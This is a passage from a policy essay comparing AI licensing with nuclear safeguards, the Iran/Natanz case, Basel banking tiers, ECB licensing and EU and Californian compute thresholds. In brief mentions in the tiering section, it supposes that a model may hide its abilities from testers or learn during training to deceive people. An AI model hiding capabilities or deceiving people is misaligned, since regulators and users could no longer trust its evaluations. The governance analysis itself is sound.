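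The IAEA's board approved a stricter text in 2005. Twenty years later, the agency announced that it could no longer draw any conclusion about countries still using the old text. Fifteen countries were still using it in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A light tier for countries without frontier AI developers would need the same tightening, because a country can buy chips much faster than it can build a reactor.

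The additional protocol, by contrast, widens inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to ones they had been visiting. Ordinary safeguards had concentrated on declared material. Under the 1997 protocol, a country also declares its uranium mines, fuel research and manufacture of equipment such as enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary, although the European Union regards it as part of the current standard.

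The conclusions that the agency drew for 2024, in a table compiled by Japan's atomic research body, JAEA, show how much difference the agreements make:

| Agreement | States | What the agency could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and additional protocol | 137 | For 75, all nuclear material was in peaceful use; for 61, the declared material was; for 1, nothing |
| Full safeguards only | 45 | For 31, the declared material was in peaceful use; for 14, nothing |
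| Safeguards on particular items, outside the treaty | 3 | The items covered were in peaceful use |
| Voluntary safeguards in nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected sites was in peaceful use or had properly left safeguards |

Only 75 of 190 states, about 39%, received the conclusion that they had no hidden nuclear material, which is probably what most people assume an inspection establishes. All 75 had signed the additional protocol. An AI certifier that visited only declared data centres could at best give a weaker assurance, covering only those centres.

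### Natanz: from licence to non-compliance

Iran's enrichment site at Natanz has been through the whole process. The national licence was never much of a check on the site, because Iran's nuclear regulator is part of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the state body that builds and runs the plants.

Iran's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1974, but the Natanz plant was not publicly known until an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Iran argued, correctly under its version of the rules, that it did not have to declare a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Most countries had by then agreed to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Inspectors first visited in February 2003, and samples taken that year contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed contaminated parts bought abroad, and later tests tended to support that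 explanation.

In September 2005 the IAEA's 35-country board found Iran in non-compliance because of some 18 years of undeclared nuclear work. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the country's enrichment plant at Natanz became public. By 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions, but the plant had kept growing. The 2015 nuclear deal limited enrichment, but the United States left it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

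A second case grew out of inspections under the additional protocol, which Iran was then applying voluntarily. The agency found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations it visited in 2019 and 2020, as its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in a statement published by the IAEA. After years of unsatisfactory answers, the board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged plants including Natanz. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, according to the IAEA (2026).

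The four Western powers' joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about Iran's unverified material, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of this is at 60%, it contains

440 × 0.6 = 264 kg of uranium-235,

or about ten and a half significant quantities. The agency's goal is to notice the loss of one within a month. Seventeen months after the attacks, Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported. Nor had they seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential agency report expressing growing concern about it.

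The inspectors were good at finding evidence once they had access, but everything after that depended on governments and was slow. The 50,000-chip training run in the first section takes 56 days, so a process that needs four years to reach its first penalty would be far too slow. In *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), complained that the attack on safeguarded sites came one day after the board's decision. Other governments may now wonder whether declaring a sensitive site makes it safer or gives an enemy a target. Countries with large data centres would have the same worry.

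### Two classes of state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though many other members think they have done little about it. The five admit inspectors only to facilities they have offered, ten of which were under safeguards in 2024.

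This unequal bargain has still worked better than many people expected. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built a few bombs and dismantled them. American security guarantees must explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome, since they gave Germany, Japan and Australia less reason to want their own weapons.

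The countries without weapons also received a promise in Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The article does not mention enrichment. Iran reads it as including a right to enrich, while the United States has often resisted the spread of enrichment plants because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An AI agreement that promised access to "peaceful AI" without defining the term would invite a similar dispute.

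India never joined the treaty, but it eventually won an exception to the bargain. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which from 1992 required buyers outside the five weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from this requirement. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and did not have to open the other eight reactors.

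Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none, and that India had a good record of not passing its technology on. But other countries had given up the option of a bomb in exchange for civilian technology, and India got the technology without doing so. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it. An AI scheme that denied chips to uncertified countries would probably face the same pressure to make an exception once one of them became an important ally or customer.

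The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a more modest attempt to keep the promise of Article IV, by letting countries run reactors without building enrichment plants. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, about enough to load one large power reactor. A country can buy some if its normal supply fails for political or other exceptional reasons, provided it has full safeguards and no unresolved problems with the agency. Donors paid about $150 million for the project, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The bank received its uranium in 2019, and no country drew on it in the first five years. That may only be because the commercial market worked, but one reactor load would not reassure a country with a dozen reactors.

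### Are chips like uranium?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), defence-policy researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. They think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already taken many to China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

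Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are also sceptical of the analogy, but they disagree about chips, which they regard as a finite physical input, much like the products of enrichment. They note that few countries can make advanced chips, and Belfield and Aguirre base their plans on the same fact. Nuclear controls have also failed at times, and a system can be useful even if it only slows the spread of a technology. It is harder to determine how many chips inspectors could miss before the system stopped being useful.

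Suppose an AI agency defined a significant quantity of chips as the number that could reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. For H100s at half their peak speed, that is

10²⁷ ÷ (0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 64,000 chips.

The roughly 300,000 chips that Plan A's inspectors might fail to find would be nearly five significant quantities. If the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, the figure Aguirre cites for image recognition, the significant quantity would drop to about 10,000 chips in two years. The IAEA has kept the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for about half a century. Some physicists think a skilled designer needs much less for a weapon, but the amount needed does not shrink every year.

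An agency could count chips, but it would have to keep recalculating how many are enough to be a concern. Chips also leave less evidence of their use than nuclear material does. Uranium particles in Iran revealed work done years earlier, but a chip looks the same after a secret training run as it does after a year of serving customers. The agency therefore has to monitor training runs as they happen, through computing logs or equipment in the data centre.

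Horowitz and Kahn's second objection is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so strict controls inconvenience relatively few people, whereas AI is spreading through the whole economy. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear programme can run power stations without making bomb-grade material, but the AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This is a strong argument against controlling every model, but a weaker one against a scheme that licenses a few dozen of the largest training runs and leaves ordinary use alone.

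They also argue that a bomb changes a country's position all at once, while AI becomes useful by degrees. Even an old, crude bomb matters enormously, but there is no comparable point at which a country "has" AI. Any threshold for AI will therefore be somewhat arbitrary. Some nuclear thresholds are arbitrary too, since 1.9 kg of plutonium is hardly safer than 2 kg, but nuclear regulators can work backwards from a known amount that makes a bomb, and AI regulators have no equivalent figure.

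Horowitz and Kahn would prefer to learn from bodies such as ICAO and the US Food and Drug Administration. Trager and colleagues base their certifier partly on ICAO, and drug approval is a form of licensing, so Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to attempts to stop AI from spreading, and less to standards or prior approval.

The nuclear comparison is weakest once a model exists. Klyman and Piliero think that governments might control who can build the most advanced models, but that preventing misuse or spread afterwards would be nearly impossible. Nuclear-style accounting could cover chips and training runs, but not copies of a finished model, because stealing a copy would leave nothing missing from the owner's stock.

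Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The non-proliferation treaty let the five nuclear powers keep developing their weapons, so it is not an exception. They think a non-proliferation regime may have to be the foundation for governing AI, though it could work less well than it has for nuclear weapons. They also want governments to reconsider an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946, which would need less intrusive monitoring but would require countries to give up some sovereignty. The treaty's record offers more support for keeping additional countries out of the top tier than for slowing the countries already in it, which ControlAI, Aguirre and Plan A all depend on.

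## Banking: national licences, common standards and heavier rules for the largest firms

In banking, the heaviest duties fall on the largest firms, wherever they are based, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the five recognised weapon states under the lightest inspection. Banking rules also spread between countries without a treaty. National authorities issue nearly all banking licences. The main exception is the euro area, where the European Central Bank (ECB) grants them all.

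### What a new bank must show

To open a bank in the United States, the founders need a charter, or banking licence, from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator. They apply separately to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance. Officials review the business plan, the source of the starting capital, and the records of the managers and main shareholders. If a new bank wants to depart significantly from its plan in the first three years, it must seek approval again. Examiners continue to check the bank throughout its life.

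An AI developer's licence could usefully include the same duty to come back before changing the plan.

Much of what examiners check is capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require banks to hold capital equal to at least a set percentage of their risk-weighted assets, meaning their loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more.

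### Standards without a treaty

Minimum capital levels come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, it has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus and expects members to put its standards into national law in full and on time. For example, the committee classes a bank as globally important at a score of 130 points, and the American regulation, reproduced on CustomsMobile, uses the same cut-off. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that many countries outside the committee also copy its standards.

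Governments have reasons to comply with the common standards even though nobody can force them to. Investors and other banks may distrust a bank from a country with weak rules, and American regulators can refuse a branch to a foreign bank that lacks comprehensive supervision at home. This power is much like the trade restrictions Trager and colleagues propose for AI.

Since 2012 members have also reviewed each other's rules, following a process described in the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments*. Reviewers compare a member's regulations with the standard and publish one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2025 the United Kingdom's rules on stable funding and large exposures received the second-highest grade, "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding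 Ratio* (2025). The EU did worse in 2014, when reviewers found its capital rules "materially non-compliant", as reported in GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*. The EU faced no penalty, and it has kept one of the main exceptions the reviewers objected to, which spares banks from holding capital against a particular risk on derivatives with ordinary companies.

The reviews compare written rules, so they don't show how well a country's examiners do their job. The ABA Banking Journal, published by the American banks' trade association, argues that reviewers mark American requirements down for technical differences even though they are stricter overall than the Basel minimum. An AI certifier could expect the same argument from any country that reached the agreed level of safety by its own methods.

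Members have also been late in adopting the standards. The latest capital standards, agreed in 2017, were due to take effect in January 2023. By the end of September 2026, three-quarters of members had published all the necessary rules, but only 47% had fully put them into effect, according to the Basel Committee. The United States was among the late members. Its regulators issued new proposals in March 2026, which Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* compares with British and European rules. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said only that she expected to finish shortly, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported. Britain and the EU had postponed parts of their own rules, partly to see what the Americans would do.

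Peer review takes even longer. The review of American rules on risk-weighted assets is due in mid-2029, more than six years after the standard's starting date, and the last members will not be reviewed until 2030. That pace is tolerable in banking because loans will change little between 2023 and 2030. If AI regulators worked this slowly, a compute threshold would be obsolete before reviewers checked whether members applied it.

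### Surcharges for the largest banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted extra protection against the failure of banks so large that governments would feel obliged to rescue them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial regulators of the major economies, has listed these banks since 2011. Each bank belongs to a "bucket" with its own capital surcharge. The score bands come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, and the bank names come from the list of 25 November 2026, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

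| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including HSBC and China's ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and Goldman Sachs |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |

The committee deliberately keeps bucket 5 empty so that the largest bank can see the higher capital requirement it would face if it grew further. If a bank ever reached bucket 5, the committee would add another bucket above it. Listed banks must also issue debt that can absorb losses, plan for their own orderly failure and meet higher standards of risk management, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

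The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* bases the score on 13 indicators, grouped into five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border business, connections to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply the result by 10,000.

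Take an invented bank, Alder, and the committee's totals for the end of 2024. Alder has €2,250 billion of exposures, against €112,282 billion for the whole sample, so its size score is

2,250 ÷ 112,282 × 10,000 ≈ 200.

| Category | Alder's figures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | €2,250bn of exposures | 200 |
| Cross-border business | €800bn of claims and €600bn of liabilities | 289 |
| Connections | €250bn of claims on financial firms, €300bn owed to them, €300bn of its own securities held by investors | 213 |
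| Replaceability | Payments, custody, underwriting and trading (score assumed) | 150 |
| Complexity | €25,000bn of derivatives, €20bn of hard-to-value assets, €130bn of securities for trading or sale | 302 |
| Average | | 231 |

Alder is in bucket 2 by two points. If it cut its derivatives by €2,000 billion, or 8%, its score would fall to 229 and its surcharge from 1.5% to 1.0%. On its €700 billion of risk-weighted assets, the lower surcharge would free €3.5 billion of capital. A bank in this position might well trim its derivatives shortly before the reporting date and rebuild them afterwards. Supervisors call this "window dressing", and the Basel Committee was still working on this problem in May 2026. An AI developer close to a compute threshold would have the same temptation.

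Because the score is a share of the total, it stays the same if all banks grow at the same rate. A fixed FLOP threshold covers more models every year, which a relative one would avoid. But a relative score would not reflect a danger that grew across the whole industry. If every leading laboratory's models became ten times better at designing weapons, none would change tier.

Formulas also have odd effects. The committee found that replaceability counted for more than it had intended, and capped that category at 500 points. The cap has kept JPMorgan, the largest American bank, out of the top bucket, according to *Substitutability cap keeps JP Morgan out of top G-Sib bucket*. American regulators apply a second formula, which counts short-term borrowing from financial markets, and each bank must meet the higher of the two results. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that when regulators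 proposed changing the second formula in 2026, JPMorgan and Bank of America objected to one part that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported. AI companies in the same tier might similarly disagree about how to measure compute.

Supervisors may override a score in rare cases, with written evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. A similar rule would have helped in the dispute over Larch, the invented AI developer. Norland would have needed unusually good reasons to put its own company in the lower tier, as would Castia to put a foreign company in the higher one.

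A move to a higher bucket takes effect 14 months after the list appears, while a move to a lower one normally takes effect at once. BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3 in November 2026, so its global surcharge will rise from 1.5% to 2.0% in January 2028. This will probably not raise the bank's overall requirement, because EU banks hold the higher of their global and European surcharges, and the ECB had already given the bank a European surcharge that reaches 2.0% on the same date, as BNP Paribas (2026) announced. The global surcharge accounted for only 1.5 points of the bank's overall 10.44% requirement for 2026, according to BNP Paribas' *2025 SREP Notification* (2025).

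### American size categories

Below the global list, the United States has its own tiers. A 2010 law imposed stricter federal standards on banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed created four categories of large banks in 2019.

| Category | Banks | Federal Reserve stress test | 30-day liquidity rule |
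|---|---|---|---|
| I | American banks on the global list | Every year | Full |
| II | At least $700bn of assets, or $75bn of cross-border business | Every year | Full |
| III | At least $250bn of assets, or $75bn in any of three other risky activities | Every year | Full, or 85% |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100bn of assets | Every two years | None, or 70% for heavy users of short-term market funding |

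In a stress test, the Fed estimates a bank's losses in an imagined severe recession. Under the liquidity rule, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The alternative tests for categories II and III apply only to banks with at least $100 billion of assets. A bank with $180 billion of assets is normally in category IV, but $80 billion of cross-border business would move it to category II. Miotti's second trigger for AI, a capability test, would work similarly.

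### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, was one of the banks that gained from the higher threshold. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise it. The bank's parent company passed the old $50 billion threshold in 2017, and its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. That put it in category IV, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024.

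The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next day they asked for another $100 billion, bringing the total to more than 80% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank that day. They then protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because they feared that the failure would spread. Two other banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, were also below $250 billion in assets. Even a bank in the lightest of the four categories could evidently threaten the financial system.

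The Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, led the review and first blamed the bank's own managers and directors, who had neglected basic risks. Supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, or made it fix the problems they found. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed the 2019 categories and a shift in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced the full liquidity requirement and fallen about 9% short of it in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

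Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had contributed to the failure. Bowman, then an ordinary member of the Fed's board, objected that a single board member had produced the review and called for an independent review. She and the banking industry blamed management and supervision.

The old rules might not have saved the bank, as critics say. No liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose most of its deposits in two days, and the Fed's stress tests assumed falling interest rates, while the danger came from rising ones. Still, a visible liquidity shortfall in December would have given supervisors a reason to act three months earlier, and the bank might have managed its risks better if it had been under the stricter rules since 2017. Raising the threshold for those rules probably made the failure more likely without being its main cause.

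Silicon Valley Bank grew through a tier before that tier's duties could take effect. This delay is the more useful lesson for AI, because a developer can increase its training compute much faster than a bank can triple its assets. An AI regulator would do better to apply each tier's duties when a developer plans a training run that would reach the tier's threshold.

By 2026 American regulators were again preparing to raise the thresholds for stricter rules. Holloway (2026) reports in *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports* that the Fed was drafting the change in September, and Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed confirmed the plan in October. Walker (2026) estimates in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that American Express and Deutsche Bank's American arm would be among the main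 beneficiaries. The Fed's Bowman also wants to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years, because growth and inflation push banks over a fixed threshold even when they have become no riskier. A Senate bill had a similar aim, according to Williams (2026) in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*.

Her argument is sound for money but doesn't apply as well to compute. A dollar buys less each year, whereas better training methods let developers get more capability from each FLOP. Raising a compute threshold just because more developers had crossed it could leave increasingly powerful models outside the rules.

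### One licensing authority for the euro area

The euro area has the closest working model of a supranational licence. A company that wants to open a bank in Ireland applies to the Central Bank of Ireland, which rejects the application if it does not meet the conditions in Irish law. Otherwise, the Irish authority sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence. The ECB has ten working days to object, which it can extend once by another ten, and it may object only if the application fails a condition in EU law. If it does not object in time, the company gets its licence. The deadline can be this short because ECB staff normally work on the file with their national colleagues well before the draft arrives.

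The ECB has this role for banks of every size, but directly supervises only the "significant" ones. A bank usually becomes significant when its assets exceed €30 billion, or when they exceed both €5 billion and a fifth of its country's economic output. The three most important banks in each country also count, so that even the smallest members have banks under ECB supervision. Joint teams of ECB and national staff supervise the significant banks, which number about 110 and hold more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervise some 1,900 smaller banks under ECB guidance, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them if it thinks this necessary.

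The ECB can also withdraw a licence, as it did in 2019 to AAB Bank in Austria. The Austrian regulator had proposed the withdrawal over failings that included weak controls against money laundering. The bank sued and lost in 2022. L-Bank, a public development bank in south-western Germany, disputed its tier. It argued that its business was too safe to need ECB supervision, even though its assets exceeded €30 billion. The EU's highest court rejected this in May 2019, but within weeks a new EU law removed the bank from the licensing rules altogether.

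Applied to AI, the euro area's system of bank supervision would give a central authority a say in every licence and direct supervision of the largest developers. National regulators would supervise the other developers, which they know better. Europe also built the system quickly. Its leaders agreed to create it in June 2012, during a debt crisis, and the ECB took over supervision in November 2014.

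But those governments already shared a currency, a body of law and a court whose judgments they accepted. The ECB can fine a bank in Milan because Italian courts recognise its authority. The United States and China share no comparable institutions, and an AI crisis would not create them in 29 months. Countries that already share institutions, such as those in the EU, could adopt the arrangement for AI much more easily, though most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

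### New banks since 2008

Strict licensing may discourage newcomers from applying. More than 2,000 new banks opened in the United States from 1990 to 2008, over 100 a year, but only seven opened in the next five years. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich used earlier patterns of entry to estimate that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation. Demand for banking was weak, and near-zero interest rates narrowed the gap between what small banks earned on loans and what they paid for deposits.

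That leaves up to a quarter for regulation, and later events suggest the share might be larger. In 2023 short-term interest rates exceeded 5%, yet fewer than ten new banks opened. On the other hand, the FDIC extended its special supervision of new banks from three years to seven in 2009, and few founders came forward after it restored the three-year period in 2016. The attitude of officials also seems to matter. In 2025 the Comptroller's office made clear that it welcomed new banks and received 14 applications, which its head, Jonathan Gould, described as nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. Several came from cryptocurrency firms, so a change in technology also played a part.

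In 2013 Britain introduced a lower tier of licence to make it easier for new banks to enter the market. A bank with this restricted licence may hold only £50,000 of deposits in total, normally for up to a year, while it hires staff, raises the rest of its capital, and finishes building and testing its systems. The licence helps because investors are reluctant to fund this work before they know whether regulators will approve the bank. Monzo, an app-based bank, received a restricted licence in August 2016 and a full one in April 2017.

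More than 25 new banks have opened in Britain since 2013. Regulators lowered the starting capital for new banks at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the restricted licence contributed. A restricted licence doesn't guarantee quick approval for a full one. Revolut, a financial app with millions of British customers, applied in 2021, received its restricted licence in July 2024 and was still waiting for the full one more than a year later.

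A regulator might similarly approve a new AI developer's plans provisionally, so that the developer could raise money for secure data centres before its first large training run. A bank with £50,000 of deposits can lose no more than that amount of its customers' money, but a dangerous model with ten users can do as much harm as one with ten million if someone steals it. A provisional AI licence would therefore have to limit what the developer may train, not just how many customers it may have.

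## How to decide which tier a developer or training run belongs in

Every boundary between tiers, including a licence's limit on what a new developer may train, requires some way to measure training runs. Bank supervisors can read a balance sheet, and laboratory staff usually know which microbe they are growing, but AI regulators have to choose what to measure. The four main candidates are training compute, tested capability (including Aguirre's criteria of autonomy, generality and intelligence), the developer's spending or revenue, and intended use.

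| Criterion | When regulators can know it | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A few weeks before training; exact total afterwards | The regulator, using data-centre records | Misses efficient models and computing at use time |
| Tested capability | During and after training | Testers with access to the model | Tests miss abilities, or the model hides them |
| Spending or revenue | From budgets and yearly accounts | Financial auditors | Misses cheap copies of expensive work |
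| Intended use | When someone declares it or starts using the model | Regulators of each industry | A general model has uses that nobody declared |

Compute is the only measure that gives a regulator a number for a particular model before the model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer knows whether the main training run will cross a threshold one to three weeks before it starts. They propose that developers report both the formula-based and the hardware-based compute figures. A large gap between the two, or a model that performed unusually well for its declared compute, would prompt an investigation.

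Checking is much harder without the developer's records. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

A developer can declare an intended use early, but the declaration means little for a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that rules based on use can apply very widely. They cite a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and similar services. A small firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides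 who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can hardly be expected to notice and deal with it.

### The European and Californian thresholds

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can try to rebut. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think developers know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before training starts. If so, the deadline falls between a week before the start and a week after it.

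When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The developer has to prove this, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of a model designated this way needs new reasons to ask for a reassessment and must wait six months, by which time a better model may have replaced it.

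The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

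California sorts developers by both compute and revenue. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and trained a model above the compute threshold before selling anything would have only the lighter duties.

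Both laws let a developer start a training run of any size without an official's approval, so neither is a licensing law. The EU's rules are closer to a licence than California's because the Commission can restrict a model.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers far more models than California's 10²⁶. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated at or above the European threshold, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Of the 33, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded California's. Epoch rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Six of the 33 were at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or below, so the 30% error that the Commission accepts could put those models on either side of the European threshold.

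Both counts have surely risen since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the following months. For the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, the best guide is still the projection of about 30 models by the start of 2027. Epoch AI expects 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would replace some of this guesswork, but it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026.

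These numbers matter because officials have limited time. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each of the 33 models from mid-2025, not counting newer ones. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

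The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to keep the threshold up to date. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

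### How fast a threshold decays

Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model with at least the abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today. Better methods and data will reduce the compute needed for those abilities. If it falls by a factor *k* each year, then after *t* years the threshold has to be

10²⁶ ÷ *k*ᵗ FLOP.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for *k* is 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

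| Value of *k* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ |

With *k* at 10, the threshold after three years is 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100 chips at half their peak speed can reach in 23 days. A data centre of that size is just below the point at which ControlAI would require a compute licence. With *k* at 50, a single H100 could reach the threshold in 19 days, and no regulator could find every chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

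The range is wide because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates *k* by finding the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute at each date. Its estimate of about 60 means the compute needed halves every two months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold. But it measures the cost of running a model, which can fall faster or slower than the cost of training one.

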